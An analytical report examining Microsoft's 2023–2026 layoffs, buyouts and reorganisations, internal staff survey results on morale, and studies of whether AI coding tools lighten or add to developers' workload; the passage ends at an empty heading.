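Learning a new tool is harder in a team that has just lost people, as many Microsoft teams have. Between January 2023 and July 2026 the company laid off nearly 30,000 employees in four large rounds, and at least 2,600 more took a buyout in spring 2026. It kept hiring, so its total headcount fell only slightly. Some employees expect that those who stay will have to take on the work of those who leave. This is plausible, but there is little evidence from inside Microsoft of how much extra work the cuts have caused so far.

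### Layoffs and buyouts since 2023

| Date | Number of people | Groups affected | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | About 10,000 laid off | Several divisions | Customers were spending less, and parts of the world were in recession or expected one |
| May 2025 | About 6,000 laid off | All levels and regions | Fewer layers of management in a changing market |
| July 2025 | About 9,000 laid off | Several divisions, including Xbox and sales | A better position in a changing market, again with fewer layers of management |
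| April 2026 (voluntary retirement programme) | About 8,750 eligible, of whom more than 30% accepted | US staff up to senior director whose age and years of service add up to at least 70, except those on sales incentive plans | A chance for long-serving staff to leave on their own terms |
| July 2026 | About 4,800 laid off | Mostly Xbox and the commercial business | A shift of people and money to the company's priorities |
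| 26 October 2026 (voluntary exit offer) | About 60,000 eligible, of whom Microsoft expects under 5% to accept | Staff up to vice president in participating teams in the US, UK, Canada and India | More choice for employees, and another way for each organisation to adapt its workforce |

Vibes lists the same numbers for the four rounds of layoffs, and Microsoft published the July 2026 figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) estimated that 8,750 people were offered buyouts by applying that percentage to a US workforce of 125,000. If exactly 30% of them had accepted, about 2,600 would have left.

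Microsoft shrank much less than these numbers suggest. *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) quotes Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, who points out that the company grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to about 228,000 in 2024 and has hired people while laying others off. It had about 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026, 5,000 fewer than a year earlier (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). The July 2025 layoffs alone removed about 9,000 people, so Microsoft must have hired roughly 4,000 more people than it otherwise lost that year.

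Shortages in particular teams explain heavy workloads better than a general shortage of staff does. Hiring an engineer for a data centre doesn't reduce the work of an Xbox team that has lost two designers. Even a direct replacement needs time to become as useful as the person who left. The company's total headcount can stay almost level while some teams have much more to do and others have less.

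Buyouts and layoffs also leave different gaps. In a layoff, management chooses which jobs to end and can stop the work that went with them, whereas in a buyout it decides only who may leave, and those employees choose whether to go. Domenique Camacho Moran, an employment lawyer, said in *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) that buyouts attract people who think they can find another good job as well as underperformers who fear dismissal. A team may therefore lose someone it badly needs on a project that nobody meant to stop.

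### The exit offer of October 2026

The exit offer is open to almost all ranks. It covers employees up to level 70 on a scale that starts at 59 for new recruits, and OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026) places vice presidents at level 70. Eligibility depends mainly on country and team, and the head of each organisation inside Microsoft chose whether to take part.

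Microsoft has not published a list of the teams the offer covers. John cites a source who told Reuters that they include AI experiences, Copilot, finance, human resources, Xbox, and Windows and Devices, but not marketing, the commercial business or security. A company spokesperson said only that some data centre, sales and marketing staff were not eligible. OPB reports that some engineering teams are also not taking part.

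John thinks the exclusions roughly show which people Microsoft most wants to keep, namely those who build its data centres, sell to businesses and protect customers from attack. But the exclusions do not separate AI work from other work, since people who build Copilot can take the money and leave. A team's eligibility may mean only that the head of the organisation thinks it could cope with losing a few people, not that management wants the whole team gone.

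In the US, leavers receive at least eight weeks' pay, health care, career services and continued vesting, which means that shares the company granted them earlier keep becoming theirs. Avier Advisors, a US financial planning firm, has published more detailed terms, which Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*, summarises:

- two weeks of base pay for every six months of service, up to 39 weeks;
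- twelve months of continued vesting;
- four months of career coaching;
- no return to Microsoft for two years.

At that rate the cash payment reaches its limit after just under ten years of service. Someone with twenty years at the company gets no more weeks of pay than someone with ten, so the offer gives the longest-serving staff less reason to leave than the spring programme did. Terms in other countries depend on local labour law, and Microsoft has not published any UK terms.

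The deadline also seems to vary. Avier puts it just before midnight on 9 December, US west coast time, while Kanchwala's newspaper gave 1 December for staff in India. Early reports mentioned only the first week of December. Everyone who accepts leaves on 31 December.

Many headlines gave the number of people eligible, which is far larger than the number likely to leave. The 60,000 eligible people are about 27% of Microsoft's 223,000 employees. A Microsoft spokesperson told John that similar programmes elsewhere had an uptake of 3% to 5% and that the company expected less than 5%. An uptake of 3% would be 1,800 people, and 5% would be 3,000, or about 1.3% of all staff. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, wrote to staff that she expected "very few people" to accept because of the opportunities for growth at Microsoft.

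The forecast could prove too low. If 30% accepted, as in the spring, 18,000 people would leave, more than in both rounds of 2025 combined. But OPB reports that the spring programme had more generous terms, and it was open only to a group of people, many of whom were probably close to retirement anyway. On 4 December, five days before the US deadline, Devadasan still reported a forecast of fewer than 3,000 in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*. There was no final count yet.

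Even a low uptake would affect many teams. If 5% accepted and each person decided independently, about 40% of ten-person teams would lose at least one member, and about 9% would lose two or more. In practice the losses would probably cluster, since people are more likely to leave a team that is already unhappy or that a friend has just left.

Teams will also have little time for a handover. According to Avier's timeline, employees can withdraw their acceptance for seven days after signing. If a US employee signs on the last day, their manager can't be sure they are leaving until about 16 December, two weeks before they go, with the Christmas holidays in between. Managers can ask people to document their work earlier, but employees who are still deciding may not want to reveal that they are thinking of leaving.

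If the letter was already circulating before 26 October, none of this can have caused the workload it describes. The exit offer matters more for 2027.

### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft wanted the 2025 layoffs to reduce the layers of management. Decisions may then pass through fewer people, which can save time. But each remaining manager usually has more people to look after. If a manager goes from eight employees to twelve, the time available for each falls by a third, and the team takes on some of the coordination the manager used to do. In summer 2026, Microsoft ordered a reduction in higher-level engineering posts. This is a different change, because many senior engineers manage nobody, but it may also leave junior staff with fewer people to ask for help.

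In January 2025 Nadella created a division called CoreAI and moved Liuson's developer division into it. GitHub joined CoreAI after GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced in August 2025 that he would leave. In March 2026 Nadella put the consumer and business versions of Copilot, which separate teams had run, under one executive, Jacob Andreou.

Several other leaders left in 2026. Herrera names Rajesh Jha, who ran the division behind Windows and Microsoft 365, and Phil Spencer, the head of gaming, both of whom retired. Ryan Roslansky, an executive vice president who had also led LinkedIn, announced his departure in the autumn. These changes did not necessarily affect daily work further down. A programmer several levels below Jha may have kept the same manager and tasks, so a list of new executives exaggerates how much reorganisation ordinary employees went through.

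Microsoft made more extensive changes in July 2026. In the commercial business, which sells to companies and public bodies, Coleman told staff that Microsoft was placing engineering experts with customers to help them adopt its technology faster. An engineer who used to build a product for thousands of customers might then work on one customer's problems. Microsoft also restructured Xbox and transferred four game studios to new management outside its control, aiming to preserve their games and current projects.

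Coleman wrote that the job cuts fell mostly on two businesses, commercial and gaming, but did not give the split between them. Endicott (2026), in *AI is changing how work gets done*, reports that the vast majority hit Xbox and gaming. If Endicott is right, the commercial business went through a large reorganisation with comparatively few layoffs, and a count of job cuts would understate how much changed there.

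Coleman also announced that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year, including about 500 that month. Moving is better for these employees than losing their jobs, but it may affect their old teams in much the same way as a departure, except that the former colleague can still answer questions. The new team gains a person who first has to learn the job.

Some employees went through several of these changes in quick succession. Between February and October 2026, Xbox staff saw their long-time leader retire, went through a restructuring with heavy layoffs, and were then offered money to leave. Human resources staff went through Coleman's reorganisation in March and received the same offer in October. The signatories' complaint that reorganisations keep coming is therefore accurate for at least these parts of the company, and in July Coleman told staff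 to expect more.

### How the changes can add to workload

When people leave, their tasks may pass to those who stay. If a team of ten loses one person and keeps all its work, each of the other nine has about 11% more to do, or more than four extra hours in a 40-hour week. If it loses two, each of the other eight has 25% more. A manager can prevent this by dropping tasks, extending deadlines or hiring a replacement, so a departure alone doesn't prove that the remaining staff had more work.

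Vibes reports that Microsoft employees told The New York Times that those who stay would absorb the work of people who leave, and that raises had been unusually small. This is a second-hand account of what a few anonymous employees said. The Times's report was about the exit offer, under which nobody leaves before 31 December, so the employees were apparently predicting the extra work. They may well have based the prediction on earlier rounds or on what a manager had told them, and either would make it more credible. It is still weaker evidence than an account of tasks that someone has already taken over.

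The company's own position indirectly supports this. Coleman wrote in a July memo that AI was not replacing the roles Microsoft eliminated that day. If so, the work of 4,800 people must have ended, left the company, or gone to other employees. The four studios took their projects with them, and design work on any cancelled games ended. In the memo, Coleman accounts for much less of the remaining work. Coleman made two commitments to staff, to make the changes that customers need and to support the people affected, but neither included reducing the workload of those who stayed.

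When people leave, the company can also lose knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer who has looked after a billing system for 18 years knows, for example, why it treats certain customers differently and which repair once made things worse. A successor may need days to work out what the engineer could have explained in five minutes. The spring programme was aimed at such long-serving employees. HCAMag's example of someone who qualified was a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company.

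An article about that programme reposted on longform.social quotes a commentator who called the danger "the erosion of institutional knowledge" and connected it to AI. He argued that teams have to adopt new technology while making up for lost knowledge, which slows them down and means someone must check more of the work. This is sensible, because an agent can read old code but cannot ask a retired colleague why it is there, and its output is harder to check when nobody else knows either. However, he was an outsider describing what usually happens, and he gave no example from Microsoft.

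A reorganisation can waste work even if no one leaves. If a new leader changes a team's priorities when a project is 80% complete, the team has spent the time but delivers nothing, and the next project starts with its deadline already set. Coleman told staff in July that engineering teams across the company would change their structure and priorities, but it is an inference that teams abandoned projects as a result. The signatories do describe rolling back features, but they blame poor AI output and features that do not work well, rather than changed priorities.

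New managers also have to learn what the team does, which commitments it has made and who is good at what, mostly from the team's meetings and written summaries. Briefing them is extra work for employees, and it carries a risk because the same manager will soon recommend their pay. Microsoft has retired its tool for written feedback from colleagues, so an employee who changes manager in spring has less on record about the months before. This link is also inferred, though it would apply in almost any company that reorganises.

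These burdens differ in how long they last. A briefing takes a few weeks and lost knowledge can take months to rebuild, while an absorbed task remains until someone removes it. Frequent reorganisation makes the short-lived burdens recur. If a team needs four months to settle after each reorganisation and is reorganised every eight months, it spends half its time settling. Employees have less time to learn a new AI agent during those months, and they may blame the agent for a workload that mostly has other causes.

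### Microsoft's explanation and the cost of data centres

Microsoft denies that AI took over the jobs it cut. Coleman's statement in July applied to the roles eliminated that day, although she added in the same memo that AI could now automate some everyday tasks. In October a spokesperson told OPB that AI was not driving the buyout programmes. Microsoft also says the exit offer is not meant to shrink the company. The spokesperson who spoke to John said the aim was to have "the right talent in the right places". EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026) reports that Nadella later defended the offer as giving workers more choice.

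Many outside observers suspect that Microsoft is really saving on staff because it spends so much on the data centres that run AI. Fortune (2026) wrote in April that large technology companies were looking for ways to trim expenses while they spent billions on such infrastructure. Bramwell (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* that the October offer came as Microsoft tried to control its labour costs without layoffs. Moran told Munis that the company may have found that it needs the jobs people do but pays too much for them.

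Ingham reports that Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, up from $64.6 billion the year before. Herrera gives a projection of $145.3 billion in capital spending for the same year, but that figure probably includes leased equipment. Hood expected the company to spend more than $50 billion between October and December 2026.

Job cuts could pay for only a small part of the increase in Microsoft's spending on property and equipment, which rose by $51.3 billion in one year. If each of the 4,800 people laid off in July cost the company $300,000 a year, a generous assumption for a worldwide workforce, the layoffs would save about $1.4 billion a year, or less than 3% of that increase. Microsoft also disclosed a $900 million charge for the spring buyouts, roughly $340,000 for each of about 2,600 leavers. On the same assumption, it would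 take more than a year to recover that cost.

But management can come under pressure to cut labour costs even if those costs are too small to pay for the data centres. Accounting rules spread the cost of a building or a chip over the years it is in use. The 2026 spending will therefore reduce profits for years, and management can offset part of that by holding down pay and headcount, which it can change much faster. The unusually small raises that employees described to the Times would fit this explanation. The tight pay budget of 2023 fits less well because it came before most of the current spending.

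The evidence that spending on data centres led to job cuts is circumstantial. Moran and the journalists infer the link because spending rose while Microsoft cut jobs, and none cites an internal budget that connects the two. Microsoft was not short of money either. Vibes, citing the Times, reports that quarterly profit rose by 32% to $36.6 billion in the week of the exit offer. Microsoft might have cut jobs at Xbox even without building data centres, since Herrera describes it as a struggling unit that dragged down the company's results. If only 3,000 people accept the exit offer, the savings will be too small to explain much by themselves.

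Both explanations can be true at once. AI may be the reason Microsoft wanted to spend less on the people who left, even if it does none of their work. That would be worse for those who stayed than if AI had taken over the work, because when a company removes a job only to save money, the tasks usually remain and somebody else has to do them. If a tool takes over a task, colleagues only have to check the results.

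## What do staff surveys show about morale?

The latest public staff survey results are from spring 2026, and they do not show the general decline in morale that the signatories describe. Microsoft's main measure of how employees feel about their work rose, although ratings of managers' coaching and feedback fell. But the results sent to all staff left out the question closest to the letter's workload complaints. The steepest fall in the published figures came in 2023, two years before Liuson told managers that using AI was no longer optional.

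### The results of spring 2026

Microsoft surveys its employees twice a year in Employee Signals. The survey's headline figure is the Thriving score, and Microsoft defines thriving as feeling energised and empowered to do meaningful work. In a separate annual survey, employees rate their manager and the leader one level above. Coleman sent staff a memo with results from both surveys, and Business Insider's *Internal Microsoft Surveys Show How Employees Feel About Managers* (2026) made it public in June.

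About 158,000 of Microsoft's 223,000 employees (71%) took part in the spring round of Employee Signals, and they wrote nearly 265,000 comments. The manager survey in April drew about 368,000 more comments. The scores are percentages of favourable answers.

| Survey | What employees rated | Score | Change since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee Signals | Thriving (overall score) | 79 | +3 |
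| | I give priority to security problems | 88 | +1 |
| | I feel included in my team | 86 | +1 |
| | My team acts in line with Microsoft's culture | 86 | new question |
| | I see how my work serves my organisation's objective | 81 | new question |
| | I have what I need to be productive | 80 | +4 |
| | I can broaden my experience in my current role | 79 | new question |
| Manager survey | Confidence in my manager overall | 85 | 0 |
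| | My manager embraces new challenges | 86 | +1 |
| | My manager creates an inclusive environment | 86 | −1 |
| | My manager invites different perspectives | 85 | 0 |
| | My manager motivates me | 82 | −2 |
| | My manager gives clear feedback | 79 | −4 |
| | My manager coaches me through daily challenges | 76 | −5 |

Apart from the two overall scores, these are the three highest and three lowest results in each survey.

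The largest rise was in the share of employees who said they had what they needed to be productive. This is awkward for the signatories, because Microsoft was pressing staff to use AI at the time. But the question is broad, and someone with a fast computer and all the software they want may answer yes even if nobody has trained them to use it. The score was also still the second lowest in the survey.

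The manager ratings fit the letter better. Employees rated their managers highest for embracing new challenges and lowest for helping with everyday ones, and the gap widened by six points. An employee struggling with a new AI agent needs the everyday help. CXM's *Microsoft’s Internal Survey Data Reveals Deterioration in Manager Support* points out that Microsoft's own 2026 Work Trend Index, a survey of 20,000 office workers who use AI, identifies support from managers as critical to AI adoption. Manager support may have declined because many managers had more people to coach after the 2025 cuts to management layers. But three in four employees still rated the coaching favourably, and confidence in managers overall did not change.

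Coleman called much of the feedback encouraging but acknowledged that many employees had shared "feelings of uncertainty and pressure as the work evolves". She promised more openness, more frequent communication and more context. She did not give a number or say whether these employees meant AI, job cuts or something else. She listed strategy, communication, processes and speed of execution among the problems raised in the comments. The mention of speed could mean that staff find the company too slow, which would be nearly the opposite of the letter's complaint about "speed-at-all-costs".

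### The questions left out

For years Microsoft had asked employees whether they were getting a "good deal", meaning a fair balance between what they gave the company and what they received. According to Business Insider's *Microsoft Survey Results Spark Internal Employee Debate* (2026), this question was missing from the results shared with staff, and employees also could not find one about their confidence in company leadership. A comment on an internal message board asking whether Microsoft had removed the good-deal question, and why, drew more than 200 approving reactions. Another employee suspected that management already knew the answer.

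Microsoft's head of employee listening replied that the company still asks both questions, but in different surveys. The good-deal question had gone to only some employees so that Microsoft could cover more topics without lengthening the survey for everyone. Microsoft confirmed the reply to Business Insider but added nothing. The Next Web's headline, *Microsoft dropped the one survey question its employees actually cared about*, therefore overstates the change.

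Asking a random group is a normal way to keep a survey short, so the reply reasonably explains why most employees did not see the question. It does not explain why no employees saw the score. 5,000 answers would be enough to estimate the company-wide figure to within about one and a half percentage points, so Microsoft could have given staff a reliable result.

The good-deal question matters here because it covers both effort and reward. An employee whose workload grows while their pay stays level should be less likely to answer yes, even if they like their team and find the work meaningful. None of the questions in Coleman's memo measures this balance, so a programmer could honestly answer all of them favourably while working ten hours a week more than a year ago.

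Business Insider reports that after low and falling survey scores in earlier years, Microsoft announced significant pay rises, partly to stop employees from leaving for competitors such as Amazon. Microsoft froze salaries the following year. Management may therefore have had a financial reason to withhold a poor score, but there is no evidence that it did so, or that the 2026 score was poor.

Another employee found the overall results confusing, because they suggested that staff had almost no concerns while thousands were raising concerns in petitions and at question sessions with executives. This comparison is weak evidence about workload, because the employee was writing mainly about Microsoft's military and immigration contracts, which none of the published questions covers.

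### Pay and earlier surveys

The best recent evidence about pay comes from employees who told The New York Times that their raises had been unusually small. Vibes, which relays the Times's report, gives no percentages and does not make clear how many of the six anonymous employees said so. Small raises could lower the good-deal score even among staff with no complaint about AI. If the employees meant the raises that followed the 2026 reviews, staff probably learned of them after the spring survey, so its results would not reflect any disappointment.

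Windows Central's *A leaked survey means we now know how Microsoft employees feel about their jobs* (2021) noted that the staff poll of that year also had no category for questions about pay, whereas 65% of employees in 2017 had thought their total pay competitive with jobs elsewhere. This was well before Microsoft made AI use an expectation, so any reluctance to share results about pay does not seem to have begun with AI. Almost 132,000 of 149,000 eligible employees, or 89%, answered the 2021 poll. The lower participation in 2026 might be a sign of disaffection, but it might also come from polling staff more often.

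The clearest evidence of falling morale comes from a third survey, Daily Signals. In their slides for an April 2026 conference, *Use data, insights, and employee listening to build your comms strategy*, Cirone, Morris and Wellings (2026) explain that Microsoft sends it to 2,500 randomly chosen employees every working day. According to leaked results in Benzinga's *Microsoft Internal Polls Leak Exposes Employee Discontent With Culture And Leadership*, the share of employees who saw a positive change in the company's culture fell from 62% to 40% between January and July 2023, and the share confident in their organisation's leaders fell from 75% to 59%. Microsoft sends about 50,000 invitations a month, so falls this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The technology site Neowin attributed the low morale to layoffs, a pay freeze and the end of the annual staff poll.

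The Thriving score has been much steadier. It was 77% in an earlier round described in an undated Microsoft interview with Dawn Klinghoffer, the company's head of people analytics, then 76% in the round before spring 2026 and 79% in spring 2026. This is consistent with the leaked figures, since people can find their own work meaningful and still distrust the executives. The Thriving score is therefore a poor guide to whether confidence in leadership has recovered since 2023. The survey question about that confidence is one of the two missing from the 2026 results.

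### Did AI investment lower morale?

The signatories link the decline in morale to the period when Microsoft increased its investment in AI, but the Thriving score does not fit that timing. Microsoft's spending on property and equipment, much of it for AI, rose by almost 80% in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and the score rose in the second half of that year. Vibes also reports that a search found no survey tying falling satisfaction to AI.

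Morale may still have fallen after the spring survey, which came before the July layoffs, the summer's tougher reviews and the October exit offer. No later scores seem to be public. Many signatories could also have been thinking of a longer period, starting in 2023 or earlier. If so, the Daily Signals figures support them on the timing.

Even then, the timing alone would not show that AI was the cause, because too much else changed in the same years. Microsoft laid off thousands of people in 2025 and announced new rules on office attendance that September in Coleman's *Flexible work update* (2025). Within one year, an engineer might lose two colleagues to layoffs, have to commute more often, receive a small raise and be expected to use an AI agent. If that engineer ended the year less happy, the order of events would not show which change was responsible or how much each contributed. Morale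 fell sharply in 2023, when there was no known rule that staff had to use AI, so layoffs and pay may be enough to cause such a fall by themselves.

Some of the decline might have happened at any employer. The slides by Cirone and colleagues include results from the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international opinion survey, in which the share of employees who trust their employer to do what is right fell from 78% in 2024 to 75% in 2025. A three-point fall at Microsoft over the same period would therefore have been average.

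A stronger version of the signatories' claim is that AI investment lowered morale by contributing to the job cuts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged to GeekWire that record capital spending, an estimated $80 billion over the past year, had put pressure on the company to reduce its operating costs. GeekWire adds that in the technology industry this usually means employing fewer people. Smith's admission is better evidence than outside observers' inferences because he was in a position to know. If he is right, AI investment helped cause the layoffs, so the two are not rival explanations for lower morale.

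But this version is about the cost of data centres, not how staff use Copilot, so it does not support the letter's claim that "enforced adoption of AI tools" has worsened morale. The remedy would also differ, because if cost pressure is the main problem, morale would stay low even if Microsoft removed AI use from every performance review.

Microsoft probably has the data to test whether the AI instruction lowered morale. It could compare how morale changed after June 2025 in Liuson's developer division and in engineering teams that had similar job cuts and pay but no such firm instruction about AI. If morale fell by the same amount in both, the instruction would be an unlikely cause. Because Daily Signals goes out every working day, the company could also check whether answers worsened after the instruction, after a round of layoffs or when the attendance rules took effect.

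### Differences between teams

The survey's company-wide score of 79 is compatible with the signatories' claim that work has become joyless "for many employees", even though most employees gave favourable answers. If 21% of the 158,000 employees who responded were not thriving, that is about 33,000 people, far more than enough to write the letter and sign it in large numbers.

The average can also rise while one division does very badly. If the Thriving score fell by 20 points in a division of 20,000 people, a rise of a little over five points in the rest of the company would still lift the company-wide score by three. Large differences between divisions are plausible at Microsoft because it has not spread its cuts evenly. In *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?*, a Seattle Times report on the May 2025 round, Halverson found that developers and product managers lost more jobs than managers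 did, although Microsoft had said it wanted fewer layers of management. Developers are also the group most firmly expected to use AI. A low score among them would be consistent with the letter, but it would be hard to tell whether the tools or the layoffs had caused it.

The survey also leaves out the 29% of employees who did not respond. If only 60% of them were thriving, the figure for the whole workforce would be between 73% and 74%, but they could equally be content and busy. Former employees can sign the letter but no longer receive the survey.

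Departures can raise the score. If 76 out of 100 employees are thriving and three of the others leave, the score rises to 78 without anyone feeling better. This probably had little effect on the spring results, since Microsoft didn't announce its first buyout of 2026 until April. It could matter more in the first survey of 2027, after everyone who accepts the October exit offer has left.

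## Do AI tools reduce software and office work or add to it?

AI coding tools help programmers produce more, including at Microsoft, but no available study shows that they have shortened the working week there. The signatories are right that the tools also create work, because somebody has to check, correct and sometimes undo what the AI writes. The evidence does not show that this extra work usually outweighs the time saved. Whether a programmer ends up with more to do depends largely on how much more output managers expect.

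Output, working hours, strain and product quality can also move in different directions. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring developers' productivity, gives an example from Microsoft unrelated to AI. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, the number of pull requests per developer rose by more than 20%, yet 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before they become part of the product. Most studies of AI coding tools count them because companies already record them, but the count is a poor guide to how long people worked, how they felt or whether the code was any good.

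### How a faster tool can lengthen the week

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a programmer who starts using an AI agent, first with the same target as before and then with a higher one.

| Hours per week (invented) | Without AI, 4 changes | With AI, 4 changes | With AI, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Testing and reviewing | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Correcting | 4 | 7 | 10.5 |
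| Learning the tools | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Meetings and other work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 37 | 50.5 |

With the target unchanged, the agent saves 12 hours of writing and adds nine hours of other work, so the week gets three hours shorter. The programmer could truthfully complain about correcting AI code all the time and still go home earlier. If correcting took ten hours instead of seven, the week would be no shorter than before.

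If the manager raises the target to six changes, the week grows to more than 50 hours, even though the programmer now produces about 19% more per hour. A manager who counts only the changes would see a 50% improvement. With these figures, raising the target by more than about 11% makes the week longer than it was without AI.

In practice a colleague often does part of the reviewing, which shifts some of the work shown in the table from the programmer to that colleague.

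### Early experiments with Copilot

In September 2022 Microsoft offered GitHub Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers. Copilot then only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results with those of trials at the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. It estimated that developers who used the tool completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with an error range of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

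In Microsoft's Copilot trial, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails raised the share to 42.5%. But the trial ended early, in April 2023, because some developers in the half without access had heard about such tools and were asking for Copilot too, two years before Liuson's email.

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a smaller trial, found no significant effect of Copilot on engineers' pull requests, coding time or time spent on email. It compared 35 engineers who had just received Copilot with 29 who went without it for three weeks. They worked at an unnamed software company that was probably Microsoft, where three of the four authors worked. Three weeks may have been too short, and some engineers hardly coded in that time because they were planning or on call. Still, some wrote in their diaries that checking the suggestions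 used up the time they had saved, so this complaint existed before the pressure to use AI.

We can't learn much about late 2026 from either trial, because a coding agent saves far more typing than a suggested line does and also leaves far more code to check.

### Output with newer tools

The best evidence that Copilot helped Microsoft's own programmers in 2025 is *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026). The three Microsoft researchers followed 16,223 engineers in the company's cloud and AI organisation for 43 weeks, from February to December. Heavy users may be better programmers, so the researchers compared each engineer's output across different weeks. In weeks of heavy Copilot use, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without it, for the same amount of time spent in coding programs and web browsers.

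The rise was largest for changes that touched seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Use of Copilot in Word, Outlook and similar programs did not predict more pull requests, which makes it less likely that the rise came only from engineers working harder in some weeks. However, engineers chose when to use Copilot and may have used it most on tasks that suited it. The figures also leave out Copilot CLI, which Microsoft moved many engineers to in 2026.

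Moderate use was associated with a 39% gain, almost as large as the gain for heavy use. Managers who pressed engineers already using Copilot regularly to use it more would therefore probably have achieved little, at least in 2025.

Heilman and colleagues deliberately measured output for a given amount of working time, so their result does not show whether engineers used the gain to finish earlier or to take on more work.

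A survey from August 2026 suggests that many Microsoft developers took on more work with AI. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers at the company and analysed 331 replies. They asked whether AI let people do anything at work that they could not do before. In 45% of the replies, developers described doing familiar work faster, and in 37% they described work that had previously been out of reach or not worth the effort. One had spent an hour automating updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The developer said they would never have done the updates by hand, so the automation improved the product but added an hour to their week.

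In the same survey, 89% of respondents said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit with their work, and none said it did not help at all. That is hard to reconcile with the tools being mainly a burden for most developers. But fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people who like AI may have been more likely to reply. The question also asked only about new abilities, so respondents had no reason to mention drawbacks.

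People can also misjudge their own speed. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and others in which developers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to late 2026. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about all self-reports, including those of the signatories.

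#### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the month of Liuson's email, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, most used Cursor or Claude Code. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 to 44 a month.

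The order itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing with practice. The researchers estimated the total gain from AI at about 46%, after allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month. Other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

Microsoft should not expect a doubling on this evidence, because the company studied set no limit on AI spending and had a lot of new code. Cost may have been one reason why Microsoft cancelled its Claude Code licences. In projects started before 2022, the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 44% in newer ones. The company in the *Dear Diary* trial had more than a billion lines of code, some of it 35 years old. If that company was Microsoft, programmers who maintain its oldest products may gain much less from the tools than those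 who build new cloud services.

AI tools increase coding more than they increase finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for the business school MIT Sloan, describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Automatic code completion raised coding activity by 40%, agents that work alongside the developer raised it by 140%, and agents that work alone raised it by 180%. But developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases than those who did not.

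The researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, so it is fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% than with the 180%. The gap is large even then, and they attribute it to steps that people still do, such as reviewing and testing. App store releases also rose without a matching rise in downloads. A Microsoft team that ships on a fixed schedule could put more into each release without releasing more often, so the 30% might understate its gain. But people at Microsoft do the same steps, and a manager who sets deadlines by how fast an agent writes code will underestimate how long those steps take.

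### Checking, correcting and undoing AI work

At the company that ordered a doubling, the total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

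This finding probably applies to Microsoft better than the doubling does, because it depends only on AI writing code faster than people can read it, not on an official target. One Microsoft developer in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues was building a tool to split up large changes, since colleagues could now generate pull requests that touch 90 files. Another spent most of their time testing and reviewing what agents had done. Heilman and colleagues also found that engineers reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks when they used Copilot heavily. So heavy users were not simply leaving the reviewing to others, but the extra code still gave the team more to review.

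It is harder to tell whether faulty AI code causes more repairs. He and colleagues estimated that the number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. Some of these may have fixed old bugs that nobody previously had time for. After an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a surge in hasty repairs.

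The letter also mentions rolling back features. The closest measure of this is the revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests at the company, but the number per developer rose by about 40% because everyone produced so many more pull requests. The share suggests that quality held up, but developers still had more changes to undo.

Reverts do not capture features that work as intended but that customers dislike, which may be part of what the signatories mean. They also miss damage that takes longer to appear. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Work on those projects sped up at first, but the code became more complex, which contributed to a later slowdown. Twenty-eight months of data from one company cannot rule out the same problem at Microsoft.

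Poor AI output can also create work for colleagues. A Microsoft executive vice president has complained about this, calling it a "doom loop", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"*. Someone might save half an hour by sending an AI draft without reading it, while five recipients each lose ten minutes working out what it means. An executive can send the draft back, but a junior employee who receives one from a manager is more likely to fix it quietly. One executive's complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but a study that measures only the sender's time savings would miss it.

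### Time to learn

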